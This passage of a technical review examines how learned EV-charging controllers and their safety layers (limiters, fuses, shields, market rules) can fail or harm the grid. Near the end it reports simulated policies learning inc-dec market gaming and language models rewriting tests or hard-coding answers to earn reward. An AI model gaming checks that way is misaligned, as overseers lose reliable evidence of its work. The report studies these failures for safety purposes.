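More meters don't help when a central system fails. One possible fallback is to cut the power of every controllable device at once. This would remove 145–245 MW of demand across the roughly 3,500 local networks where this operator may eventually use such control. The team thinks the wider grid could absorb this, though a larger operator, or several sharing one cloud service, could cause a bigger sudden drop in demand.

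### Flexible connections

A flexible connection gives a site more capacity than the network can always supply, if the site agrees to reduce its power when asked or at agreed times. Charging companies accept this because they might otherwise wait years for a new cable. In California, PG&E has offered charging sites such connections while it reinforces the local network. In the Netherlands, the transmission operator TenneT sells large customers a contract that guarantees access for 85% of the hours in a year.

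The EU's 2024 electricity market reform, Directive 2024/1711, requires national regulators to create a framework for these agreements in areas short of capacity. An agreement must state how much power the customer can always use and how much is flexible. The customer must install a certified power control system, which keeps the site's total power below the limit in force. American manufacturers can have similar devices certified under UL 3141.

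A certified limiter is the closest of these mechanisms to a shield on charging power. It measures the whole site, acts before an overload lasts long enough to do damage, and doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. But it limits only the site's total power. It can't detect whether charging one car now will leave another unfinished at seven in the morning, or whether other customers have already overloaded the cable outside.

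### Fuses, relays and inverter trips

If remote control fails during an overload, the fuses in the local substation are the next layer of protection, and when they blow, customers lose power. Weitzel and colleagues give this as their reason for studying the reliability of the chain.

A fuse is designed to react late. A 160 A fuse on a 400 V three-phase street cable is rated for about 111 kW but can carry 139 kW for two hours or more without melting, so a policy could overload the cable by a quarter every evening and never blow the fuse. At higher currents the fuse melts and disconnects every house on the cable until an engineer replaces it.

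Protective relays measure a quantity such as current, voltage or frequency, and open a circuit breaker when it crosses a threshold for long enough. Some use a simple model, of the kind a shield uses, to estimate the temperature of a transformer or cable from its recent current. These relays still act only after the equipment gets too hot, whereas a shield would apply the same model to the policy's next command and reduce the charging beforehand.

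A V2G charger's inverter also trips only after voltage or frequency has stayed past a threshold for a set time. Disconnecting helps if the car's discharging raised the voltage, but if the voltage is too low and the car was supplying power, disconnecting lowers it further. The trip doesn't change the policy, so once the voltage recovers and the charger reconnects, the policy may send the same command and cause another trip.

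These devices work like an emergency stop. They can prevent a fire or protect someone repairing a line, and no charging policy should operate without them. But they don't substitute a safe action that keeps the service running, and a fleet that has sold reserve fails to deliver it each time they act.

### What counts as an independent layer?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for systems that prevent harm by working correctly. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, separates ordinary control systems from the safety functions that protect people when those systems fail. Engineers assess each hazard and give its safety function an integrity level from 1 to 4. A rarely needed function must fail fewer than one in a hundred times it is needed at level 2, and fewer than one in a thousand at level 3.

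A designer can leave the ordinary controller outside these requirements, but under IEC 61508 can't then claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The safety functions must also be separate from the controller and independent of it. This suits a learned policy well, because nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. Inside the safety functions, however, the standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 or above.

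Independence matters because shared failures quickly cancel the benefit of a second layer. Suppose a policy and its safety layer each fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the figure is about

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.0011

or 0.11%, some ten times as high.

In charging, the most likely common cause of failure is a faulty meter. Suppose houses behind the 42 kW transformer draw 25 kW, but the meter reports 20 kW. The policy proposes 22 kW of charging, a correction layer using the same reading approves it, and the transformer carries 47 kW. An operating envelope calculated from other data might catch the error, though it may reach the site through the same internet connection and gateway as the policy's commands. A fuse responds to the actual current and doesn't depend on the meter or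 the software.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies these ideas to AI. This technical report covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. A learned charging policy behind a certified limiter belongs in the last category. The report's guidance is not binding. A successor series, TS 22440, has the same scope, according to the British standards body BSI. ISO/IEC registered the first part of the series, on requirements, as a new project in May 2024.

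### Does the EU AI Act treat a charging controller as high-risk?

A controller that only schedules charging is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act if a malfunction wouldn't endanger anyone. Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity as high-risk, but the purpose of a policy that cuts bills is not to protect the grid. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 strengthen this reading. According to ComplexDiscovery, AI that only optimises performance is no longer automatically high-risk when its failure poses no health or safety risk.

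The answer could be different for a policy that controls so much reserve that its failure would cut off customers. It is even more likely to be different for a learned shield, because a shield's purpose is protection. An operator may therefore face fewer obligations if it pairs a learned policy with a conventional shield than if the shield is also learned.

The amendments also delayed the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper confirms in a table that the new date covers critical infrastructure. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built in as a safety component of products under EU safety law. High-risk systems will need risk management, automatic logs and human oversight, including a way to stop them. The Act doesn't require each action to be checked before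 it takes effect.

### How much can an operator leave to these layers?

There is a good argument for leaving grid protection to the network operator. The operator has records of the whole feeder, while an aggregator sees mainly its own chargers. The operator is also legally responsible for the voltage and has the authority to reduce power. Its limits and the fuses stay the same when someone retrains the policy. An aggregator would probably protect the feeder less well with its own voltage model, built from guesses about the cables, than with the operator's envelope.

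This argument is close to decisive when the cars only charge and the transformer's other load always fits within its rating. Protecting the transformer then requires only a one-step check, which an accurate envelope, a device that enforces it and a low default cap can provide.

The argument weakens if the policy relies on the outer layers every day, because engineers design many of them for rare use. A layer that fails 1% of the times it is needed has a 1% chance of failing in a year when it is needed once, but a 33% chance of failing at least once in a year when the policy congests the network 40 times. The Australian envelopes seldom had to restrict anyone, so their record is poor evidence of how well they would work under a policy that charges up to the cap every evening.

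The outer layers also can't detect a shortage of stored energy. No envelope, curtailment signal or fuse would have reacted when the 150-car fleet in the previous section had too little stored energy to sustain the promised 1 MW.

An envelope can even cause a shortfall. If a local operator lowers the export cap to 5 kW per car, as in Canberra, the same 150 cars can together discharge at no more than 0.75 MW, however full their batteries are. The local operator may not know that the fleet has sold reserve, and the transmission operator may not know about the cap. The aggregator knows the battery levels, the reserve contract and the envelope, so it is the one that can check whether they are compatible before the frequency falls.

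## Can many controllers that each obey their limits still destabilise the grid?

They can, because a cap on each charger's power doesn't restrict how many chargers change their power at once. Suppose 500,000 cars in Great Britain start charging at 7 kW in the same second. Together they add 3.5 GW. According to NESO's *Operability Strategy Report* (2026), from Britain's system operator, the grid must hold at least 120 GW·s of kinetic energy. By the swing equation, the frequency would start to fall at

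50 × 3,500/(2 × 120,000) = 0.73 Hz per second.

If electric cars drawing about 3.6 GW in total all started charging at once and nothing else reacted, grid frequency would fall to 48.8 Hz, where Britain begins to disconnect customers automatically, in under two seconds. If the same cars start at an even rate over ten minutes, they add about 6 MW per second, which power stations and batteries can follow. In both cases every charger stays within its rating, and every site could be within its operating envelope.

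The example is extreme, since real cars take a few seconds to reach full power and commands don't all arrive together. But the grid is becoming more sensitive to sudden jumps in demand. NESO has recommended lowering the minimum inertia to 102 GW·s, and Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) approved that policy in May. At 102 GW·s, the same cars would make the frequency fall initially at 0.86 Hz per second. Demand on the transmission grid also fell to a record low of 12,912 MW in the summer of 2025, when an extra 3.5 GW would have been a sudden increase of 27%. However, NESO now buys faster reserves, and it credits them with helping the grid withstand the simultaneous loss of three power station units in 2025.

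### Synchronised behaviour on real grids

European power stations already act in step because of the way the electricity market works. Demand changes smoothly, but generators sell their output in blocks of time and adjust it in steps at the start of each block. The frequency jumps or dips until reserves correct the mismatch. Most day-ahead trading in Continental Europe used hourly blocks until 1 October 2025, when quarter-hour blocks replaced them. Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations in the European Power Grid*, compared the last three months of 2024 with the same months of 2025:

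| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at least 75 mHz above 50 Hz | 2.23 h | 0.61 h |
| Time at least 75 mHz below 50 Hz | 3.49 h | 1.70 h |
| Hours with a deviation above 100 mHz | 62 | 39 |
| Strength of the hourly pattern (mHz²) | 352 | 185 |
| Strength of the quarter-hourly pattern (mHz²) | 359 | 467 |

The last two rows give the level that 90% of hours stayed below. Shorter blocks replaced large hourly steps with smaller, more frequent ones. The comparison covers only one season before the change and one after, and such figures vary a lot from year to year. But large deviations were still common in the three months just before the change, so an earlier downward trend probably doesn't explain the improvement.

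One sharp dip in frequency still occurs after the reform, at 22:00. Böttcher and colleagues tentatively attribute it to wind turbines slowing down together to meet night-time noise limits. If they are right, turbines that each obey a local rule are together disturbing the frequency of a continental grid.

These deviations are usually harmless. In 2025, Continental Europe's frequency was outside its standard range for 13,922 minutes, within the annual target of 15,000, according to ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report* (2026). They become dangerous when they coincide with another fault. In January 2019, a large deviation combined with a technical error in the frequency control system, and about 1.5 GW of load lost supply.

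Software clocks can have a similar effect. In *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025) found market patterns in the frequency of European grids, including Britain's, and another pattern that repeats exactly every minute in nine grids around the world. They traced the second pattern to the software in backup batteries for computers, which runs a self-test every minute. On a German research campus, the pattern appeared only at transformers that supply such batteries. On Mallorca, it was absent in 2019 but present in 2025, after companies had installed large batteries on the Balearic Islands.

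In the Nordic grid, the pattern regularly exceeds 10 mHz, enough to activate reserves there. In Britain, its effect on frequency grew between 2014 and 2021 because inertia was falling, while the power behind it didn't grow significantly. The campus measurements convincingly identify one source but can't establish its share of the worldwide pattern. Hartmann and colleagues don't rule out other sources, and they measured similar pulses from a smart baking oven. The pattern is the closest measured case to thousands of charging controllers acting in step, and it came from a routine that no one designed to affect the grid.

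NESO also lists step changes in demand from equipment on local grids among the problems it had to manage in 2025. It expects electric transport and heating to bring faster swings and larger steps, though it doesn't attribute the 2025 steps to cars. It wants new ramping rules for small devices, because their combined effect at the boundaries of Britain's half-hour trading periods needs to be managed like that of a large power station. More homes may soon respond to those boundaries. By mid-June 2026, more than 11.3 million smart meters had moved to half-hourly settlement, which allows suppliers to offer tariffs that follow the market, according to the UK government's *Clean flexibility roadmap 2026 update* (2026).

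### Cheap hours and rebound

Cheap-rate tariffs move charging out of the evening peak, but they can create a new peak when the cheap period starts. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of how price-driven charging affects local grids. Six used field experiments or meter data, and five of those found a new peak. Nearly all of the 38 simulations also found one, and in many of them the peak at least doubled.

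Hirth argues that most of the simulations give exaggerated results because 34 of them fix the electricity price in advance. In a real market, if millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, the price in that hour rises and other hours become more attractive. Hirth modelled 100 German households, half of them with cars that charge and discharge according to price. The local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices, even after allowing for the extra electricity the cars consume, but by 5% when prices responded to the cars.

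This argument is strong for hourly totals, but it doesn't cover the jump in demand at the start of an hour. The model uses hourly intervals, so it can't distinguish cars that all start charging at 02:00 from cars that start over the following ten minutes. It also assumes that electricity retailers predict their customers' response correctly, but Hirth reports anecdotal evidence that they don't yet allow for it. Even with responsive prices, new peaks can appear in neighbourhoods with many more electric cars than the national average, or where cars charge at high power.

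A different kind of rebound can follow an order to reduce charging. Suppose ten cars plug in every ten minutes in one area, and each needs an hour at 11 kW. Normally 60 cars charge at once and draw 660 kW. If the network operator limits each car to 4.2 kW for an hour, cars finish more slowly while new ones keep arriving, so 100 are charging by the end. When the limit ends, the load jumps from 420 kW to 1,100 kW, two-thirds above its usual level. The Canberra cars produced a small rebound of this kind after their emergency response. An operator can reduce the jump by lifting the limit for a few cars at a time, although the cars still need the delayed energy.

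### Would learned controllers synchronise more?

There appears to be no public report of learned charging controllers acting in step, but the way companies train and deploy them gives reasons to expect it.

Even a weak tendency to act together matters in a large fleet. Suppose each of n chargers changes its power by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and any two chargers have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the total change is

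σ·√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

If 100,000 chargers act independently and each one's load has a standard deviation of 3 kW, their total load has a standard deviation of about 1 MW. With a correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of chargers, it is 95 MW. Grid planners have always relied on customers using power independently, because households don't all boil their kettles in the same second.

Under any cost-minimising controller, chargers that receive the same price signal tend to charge at the same time. Using one vendor's policy on many chargers can strengthen this effect, because a neural network with the same weights gives the same output for the same inputs. Cars arrive at different times with different energy needs, which spreads their responses, but a large price change can outweigh those differences. Companies that train separately may also end up with similar policies if they use the same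 simulators and historical prices. Prices in a fixed record don't rise when many cars respond to them, so a policy trained on that record can't learn to avoid hours when many other cars are charging.

Timing adds to the problem. Many charging controllers recalculate every 15 minutes. If they all send new commands on the quarter-hour, charging power changes at the same time as the power stations change their output.

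*Pricing and Electric Vehicle Charging Equilibria* (2022) questions predictions that cars will crowd into the same hours, because they assume drivers care only about cost. It examines whether the crowding would still occur if drivers also disliked the inconvenience. This objection is weaker for a learned controller, which will pursue cost alone if its reward includes nothing else.

A learned controller won't necessarily be worse than an ordinary timer. Timers set to the start of a cheap tariff period switch on almost simultaneously, and a policy that responds to each car's circumstances could spread charging better. But a learned fleet is harder for a grid operator to predict than a set of timers, because the vendor can change the whole fleet's behaviour with one software update.

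### The Iberian blackout

Devices can also act together without a shared clock or price if they disconnect under similar conditions. This happened on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E published its final report in March 2026. The accompanying briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls the blackout the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

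Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded transmission lines raise it. Shortly after noon, power flows began to oscillate. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but that these measures also raised the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. From 12:32, large plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so they also absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose further. Operators had more equipment that could absorb reactive power, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

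| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation near Badajoz disconnects |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
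| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining generators. Rooftop solar systems also tripped. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours.

Some generators disconnected too early. The panel found trip thresholds below the required values, and some plants tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage spike to pass. But even correct settings would have left little margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, compared with a ceiling of 420 kV elsewhere in Europe. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, so the margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the point where they could disconnect was at most 5 kV.

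The voltage rise that led to the blackout in Spain exceeded 1.1 p.u. for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so this rise did not qualify. This detail comes from a passage of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it is meant to correct low frequency, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much higher inertia.

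The published findings on the blackout describe no role for vehicle charging or learned controllers. The blackout supports only a narrow lesson for charging fleets, that protection which suits each device can spread a disturbance when many devices trip together. The panel recommends that grid operators check generators' trip settings against the needs of the whole system, and that small solar installations stay connected during short periods of high voltage.

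### Random delays and ramp limits

Great Britain has a rule against synchronised charging. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a smart charger to wait for a random time before it starts charging or changes its power. By default, the charger draws a new delay of up to 600 seconds each time. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. *The future is smart*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the government introduced the rule for grid stability. Owners can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply while a charger is providing a response service to the grid.

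A ramp limit is an alternative that makes each charger raise its power gradually. ev.energy, a charging software company, has been working on one with the industry. A ramp can't remove the initial step completely, because the usual charging standard doesn't allow a current below 6 A, or about 1.4 kW on a single-phase supply. For the 500,000 cars, the options compare as follows:

| How charging starts | Sudden step | Increase after that | Average energy delayed per car |
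|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 3,500 MW | None | None |
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | None | 5.8 MW/s | 0.58 kWh |
| Random delay of up to 30 minutes | None | 1.9 MW/s | 1.75 kWh |
| 10-minute ramp from 6 A | 690 MW | 4.7 MW/s | 0.47 kWh |

A delay averaging five minutes hardly matters for a car that is parked all night. It matters more for a controller that adjusts charging every 15 minutes, because each charger would spend a third of its time at the previous setting. EVerest's *UK Smart Charging Regulations*, a guide for open-source charger software, calls the delay feature "quite annoying to use".

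The British rule covers reductions as well as increases, so as written it could delay a shield's command to cut charging by up to ten minutes. A warm transformer can usually tolerate that, but a shield for a tighter limit would have to act earlier, assuming that charging continues at the old power throughout the delay. The rule exempts commands that have already had an equivalent random delay, so an aggregator can stagger its routine commands centrally, but an urgent correction can't use that exemption.

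Spreading the start over ten minutes doesn't reduce the final load. All 500,000 cars still end up drawing 3.5 GW, and any transformer they overload remains overloaded. Even then, the load would rise by 350 MW per minute, seven times the limit proposed for high-voltage direct-current links with other countries. NESO's *The Grid Code* summarises that proposal, which was estimated to save £865 million in balancing costs from 2023 to 2030.

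### Shared budgets and joint shields

Random delays and ramp limits apply to individual chargers, so the total ramp doubles if the number of cars doubles. A shared budget limits the total. Suppose a grid operator can accept an increase of 300 MW per minute and divides it equally among five fleets. If each fleet stays within 60 MW per minute, the total cannot exceed 300 MW per minute.

Dividing the limit into shares leaves capacity unused when some fleets don't need theirs. If only one fleet wants to start charging, its 100,000 cars need nearly 12 minutes to reach 700 MW, although the grid could have accepted them in less than two and a half. The operator could reassign unused shares, but that requires reliable communication and a safe default for any fleet that loses contact. The operator also needs authority over competing companies, because an aggregator gains nothing by keeping to its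 share if the others ignore theirs.

Shields that act separately can cause instability themselves. Suppose two charging sites share a transformer with 22 kW available to them, and each draws 15 kW. Both shields detect the 8 kW overload, and each cuts its own site's load by 8 kW, so the total falls from 30 to 14 kW. Both then detect 8 kW of spare capacity and let their sites use it, which returns the total to 30 kW. The load can swing between these values indefinitely, although each shield's correction would be exactly right if the other site's load stayed constant.

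A joint shield avoids this by checking both proposals together. If P₁ and P₂ are the sites' charging powers, its safe action set is

P₁ + P₂ ≤ 22 kW.

If two charging sites share a 22 kW limit, one site may use all 22 kW while the other is empty. Two separate shields can't safely allow this without communicating, so they need fixed shares, such as 11 kW each. Half the capacity then goes unused whenever one site is empty.

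A joint shield needs little computation when it only has to limit a simple sum. The computation becomes much harder if the shield must also protect each driver's deadline, the voltage along several streets and the energy promised as reserve. A joint shield must also receive every proposal before any charger acts, so a slow connection delays the whole group and a failure can affect every charger in it.

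Designers can compromise by giving each site its own shield and a guaranteed bound on the behaviour of the other sites. Each shield then checks its own chargers against the worst case that those bounds allow. Chargers outside the scheme also use capacity, so if an unshielded 7 kW charger is on the same transformer, the two sites can safely share only 15 kW. On a national grid, the operator would have to reserve some capacity for every older charger and timer that might switch on at the same moment.

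## How can a learned controller do harm without breaking a limit it is checked against?

A check compares a prediction with a limit. The limit can be right while the prediction is wrong, because a cable is recorded incorrectly or a house has no meter. Other harms, such as battery wear, have no limit to check against. An optimising policy makes both problems worse because it tends to use everything the check allows, and at the edge of the allowed range even a small error can cause a violation.

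### An exact limit and a wrong cable

In the earlier example of ten cars at the end of a cable, the cable's recorded resistance is 0.10 ohms, so the check allows 80 kW, which should keep the voltage at its lower limit of 0.95 p.u. If the real resistance is 0.12 ohms, 80 kW lowers the voltage by 0.12 × 80,000/160,000 = 0.06, from 1.00 to 0.94 p.u., even though every charger operates as commanded. The true maximum is about 67 kW.

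The error does harm only between 67 and 80 kW. If the fleet's power varied evenly between 0 and 80 kW, it would be in that range a sixth of the time. A policy that minimises cost charges at exactly 80 kW in the cheapest hours, so it breaks the voltage limit in all of them.

Errors in the records of different streets don't cancel out, because spare voltage on one street doesn't raise the voltage on another. Suppose three streets all have 0.10-ohm cables, but the records give 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 ohms. The check then allows 100, 80 and 67 kW. If the fleet uses each allowance in full, the first street falls to 0.94 p.u. while the third stays at 0.96, even though the records are correct on average.

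*Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) trained voltage controllers on simulated networks of 14 and 200 buses with deliberately wrong impedances. The controllers still kept voltages at safe levels, though the errors could make them worse at reducing power losses. This is only partly reassuring for vehicle charging, because those controllers were meant to keep the voltage in range, while a charging policy that earns more by drawing more power has an incentive to draw as much as its check allows.

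### Phases, switches and missing meters

A voltage check also depends on records of which phase each customer is connected to, because many home chargers use only one phase of a three-phase street supply. Suppose six cars charge at 7 kW each through 0.1 ohms of cable. With two cars on each phase, the currents balance and the voltage falls by 2.6%. With four cars on one phase and one on each of the other two, the voltage on the first phase falls by about 9%, because its wire carries more current and some of that current returns through the neutral wire. If the records wrongly show an even split, the check predicts 0.97 p.u. when the real voltage is 0.91 p.u.

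Records can also become wrong suddenly when engineers supply a street from its other end during repairs. The resistance between a charging site and its substation might then rise from 0.02 to 0.08 ohms, and 80 kW of charging would lower the site's voltage by 4% instead of 1%.

Geth's warning about poor network data in Australia suggests that such errors matter in practice. But no one appears to have published a count of how often these errors have led a charging controller, learned or otherwise, to break a voltage limit.

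A check that covers too few points can miss a violation even when its records are perfect. Suppose a meter at the chargers reads exactly 0.95 p.u. Beyond the meter, a cable with 0.05 ohms of resistance supplies houses drawing 20 kW, so the last house receives only 0.944 p.u.

The same measurement can also mean different things in a simulator and at a real site. In the simulations of Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, a port status of "connected but accepting no power" always means a full battery, but at a real site the car may have paused its own charging. Their tests with corrupted data were also lenient, because the rule-based dispatcher underneath the learned policy still received the correct status, which would not be possible at a real site.

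### Averages that hide peaks

Many connection contracts limit the mean power over 15 minutes. A site with a 44 kW limit can draw 110 kW for six minutes, then nothing for nine, and meet the limit exactly. Because heating grows with the square of the current, this produces 2.5 times as much heat in the cable over the quarter-hour as a steady 44 kW would. On the 0.10-ohm cable, the voltage drops to 0.93 p.u. during those six minutes. If the other four minutes of a ten-minute averaging interval are at 1.00 p.u., the recorded mean is 0.96, which passes a lower limit of 0.95.

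If a policy's reward penalizes exceeding the limit on the 15-minute mean but not short peaks, training does not favor steady charging. The policy can therefore produce short peaks without having learned to exploit the averaging.

Constraints used in training can have similar gaps. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of test problems for learned grid controllers, built with transmission operators. One constraint counts the overloaded lines in each five-minute step, so a line at 101% of its limit counts the same as one at 150%. The simulator disconnects a line only after more than two overloaded steps. In principle, a policy could overload a line for ten minutes, relieve it for five and start again without the line being disconnected.

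Marchesini and colleagues do not report a policy doing this, but they found that policies trained with constraints overloaded lines more severely than policies trained without them, probably because the constrained problem was harder to learn. They also acknowledge that disconnecting an overloaded line is unrealistic, since real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating.

People can profit in electricity markets by exploiting rules that apply only to averages. *The inc-dec game and how to mitigate it* (Holmberg, 2024) explains that day-ahead trades have to balance only on average over each delivery period. A power station that cannot change its output quickly can sell a full hour of output at the day-ahead price, then buy back part of it more cheaply when demand dips within the hour. Holmberg estimates that this involves at most about 5% of output, and expected Europe's move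 from hourly to quarter-hourly periods to reduce that share.

### The power that EV2Gym leaves out

EV2Gym, the simulator used for the TC-CPL results, leaves charging losses out of the transformer's load. Suppose a transformer has a 42 kW limit and houses use 20 kW. If the simulator counts 22 kW of charging, it records a load of 42 kW. At 95% efficiency the cars draw 23.2 kW, so the transformer carries 43.2 kW, which is above its limit.

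Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues recalculated the overload on their single transformer with the losses included. It rose from 1.86 to 2.13 kWh a day under the Round-Robin rule, and from 0.008 to at most 0.014 under TC-CPL policies with a fifth of the usual training.

Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues credit most of the learned policies' advantage to learning itself. But the policies also trained against a limit 5% below the real one, which leaves room for charging losses. In the example, the lower limit is 39.9 kW, which allows 19.9 kW of counted charging. The cars then draw 20.9 kW, and the transformer carries 40.9 kW. This margin always covers the losses if the houses are not exporting solar power and charging is at least 95% efficient, as it was in the simulation. At 90% efficiency with no other load, the cars would draw 44.3 kW for 39.9 kW of counted charging, which exceeds the real limit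 of 42 kW. Covering charging losses also leaves less of the margin for a wrong meter reading.

The same count affects the policy's main task. A fleet that appears to match a purchase of 44 kW could be drawing 46.3 kW, and the operator would have to pay for the difference.

### Harms without a limit

Frequency, voltage and loading limits protect the grid, but not a car's battery. Suppose a 60 kWh battery costs €6,000 and lasts for 1,500 full cycles. Each kilowatt-hour that passes through it costs the owner about 6.7 cents in wear. A V2G policy that ignores this cost will buy electricity and sell it back for a gain of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. The aggregator makes money and the driver loses more, without any grid limit being broken. Designers can include battery wear in the reward, as *HetGPS* does, but the driver's protection then depends on how heavily someone else chose to weight it.

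A controller can also pass every check while treating drivers unequally. In the earlier example, the correction that changed commands as little as possible reduced charging by 3 kW for each car at the end of a cable and by 1.5 kW for each car halfway along. If this happens for two hours on 250 evenings a year, each driver at the end waits for 1,500 kWh of charging over the year, twice as much as a driver halfway along. The correction solved its mathematical problem exactly, but that problem did not include a requirement to share the reductions over time.

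A controller can meet a limit on the average and still leave some cars short of charge. On the single transformer, TC-CPL comfortably met its requirement for mean satisfaction, yet 9% of cars left with less than 95% of their expected charge, and 2.1% left with less than 80%.

### Getting paid for congestion

A fleet can also profit from a bottleneck in the grid while obeying every limit. Most European countries have a single nationwide day-ahead electricity price, and the day-ahead market ignores bottlenecks inside each price zone. If the resulting trades would overload a line, the system operator corrects them by redispatch, which Hirth and Schlecht describe in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets* as raising output downstream of the congestion and lowering it upstream.

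Where operators pay market prices for redispatch, a company that expects congestion can trade in a way that makes it worse on paper, then accept payment to relieve it. This strategy is called the increase-decrease game, or inc-dec gaming. Suppose a fleet on the importing side of a bottleneck needs 1 MW for an hour. It buys 3 MW day-ahead at €80 per megawatt-hour. The operator, facing what looks like a larger overload, pays €200 per megawatt-hour for reductions. The fleet sells back the 2 MW it never needed and makes

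2 × (200 − 80) = €240.

The cars charge exactly as they would have anyway. A shield that checks their charging power has nothing to correct, because the harm comes from the purchase.

Inc-dec gaming became notorious during the California energy crisis of 2000–2001. Holmberg cites an estimate by the British regulator Ofgem that it added £19–36 million to the cost of managing congestion between Scotland and England. He also cites a Bloomberg estimate that wind farms overstating their planned output cost consumers about £100 million a year. These cases involved producers. Consumers have mostly been too small to take part, but Holmberg expects this to change as aggregators combine them.

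A company can profit from this strategy without dominating its local market. *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets* (Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues, 2026) found that the strategy is rational even with strong competition and uncertainty about the network's limits. The paper tested seven variations of the market, and none eliminated the strategy entirely.

The threat is probably smaller on the local networks where most cars charge because, as Holmberg summarises, local operators are harder to predict, trade smaller volumes and can reinforce their lines sooner. A fleet also gains nothing by causing an intervention under Germany's scheme for curtailing home chargers, which gives customers a lower network fee however often the operator intervenes. For schemes that do pay for each reduction, Holmberg recommends rules on the baseline, the consumption against which the operator measures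 the reduction.

### Was the controller exploiting anything?

The same violation can have different causes, and they need different remedies:

| Cause | Example | Would a simple charging rule do the same? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model error | A wrong resistance lets a busy fleet pull the voltage too low | Yes, whenever it charged that much | Better data or a margin |
| Training that selects for the error | A policy moves load to the street with the most favourable wrong record | Only by chance | Better data, then retraining |
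| Strategic behaviour | A fleet buys power it doesn't need and sells it back | No | A different market rule |

Ordinary model error is common and well documented. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026), a learned controller on a real fusion machine followed its targets, but with persistent errors that did not appear in simulation. The simulator had smoother input data and left out equipment delays. Nothing suggests that the controller had learned to exploit the missing delays. The EV2Gym power count is also ordinary model error, since it affected Round-Robin, which does not learn, far more than the trained policies.

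Retraining could favour behaviour that exploits errors in the check. Suppose an operator retrains its policy on data from the three streets with different records and rewards it for energy delivered. The policy will learn to deliver the most energy on the street where the check is too lenient, even if it has no representation of cables or errors. There appears to be no documented case of a learned charging controller exploiting a simulator error or a faulty shield in this way. This is only weak evidence that such behaviour is rare, because few learned controllers have run on real chargers and researchers rarely look for it.

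The evidence for strategic behaviour is stronger, though it comes from simulations. In *Exploring Market Designs for Enhanced Flexibility Procurement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zobernig, Fanta and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to maximise profit by bidding in a day-ahead market and a redispatch market on a six-bus network. After about 2,000 training steps, it had converged on the optimal strategy from an economic model and earned 99.8% of that model's profit. Most of the profit came from inc-dec gaming, which no one had programmed into the policy.

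The team had chosen a market known to be open to gaming, and the bidder had power over local prices. When they let the operator use the same reserved capacity for both balancing and redispatch, the policy's profit fell slightly because opportunities became harder to detect. A more complex market may therefore be harder for a policy to game, though it is also harder for a regulator to analyse.

Learned agents in simulation have also created physical congestion for profit. They overloaded local lines with flexible loads so that the operator had to buy reactive power from generators that the agents also controlled. The agents had this leverage because the operator's program treated its voltage and loading limits as absolute, so it had to buy the reactive power even at a very high price.

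### Parallels outside the grid

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the environment contains a bug or an omission, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy. Inc-dec gaming is closer to the first kind, and a simulator that leaves out charging losses is closer to the second.

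The clearest recent examples come from language models. The dataset in *SimHack* (2026) records training runs on 992 programming problems in which a model could earn a high reward by rewriting the tests meant to judge its program. In another set of 950 problems, it could hard-code the answers to the visible examples. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes agents assigned to repair computer systems. Some intentionally chose a temporary recovery over a lasting repair because it would pass the checks.

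These examples show how easily training and testing can reward the wrong thing, but they don't establish how often this would happen with a charging policy. A charging policy outputs one number per charger, so it can't rewrite the meter the way a language model that writes programs may be able to alter its own test. It can exploit errors only by changing when and where cars charge.

### Do grid limits stay still?

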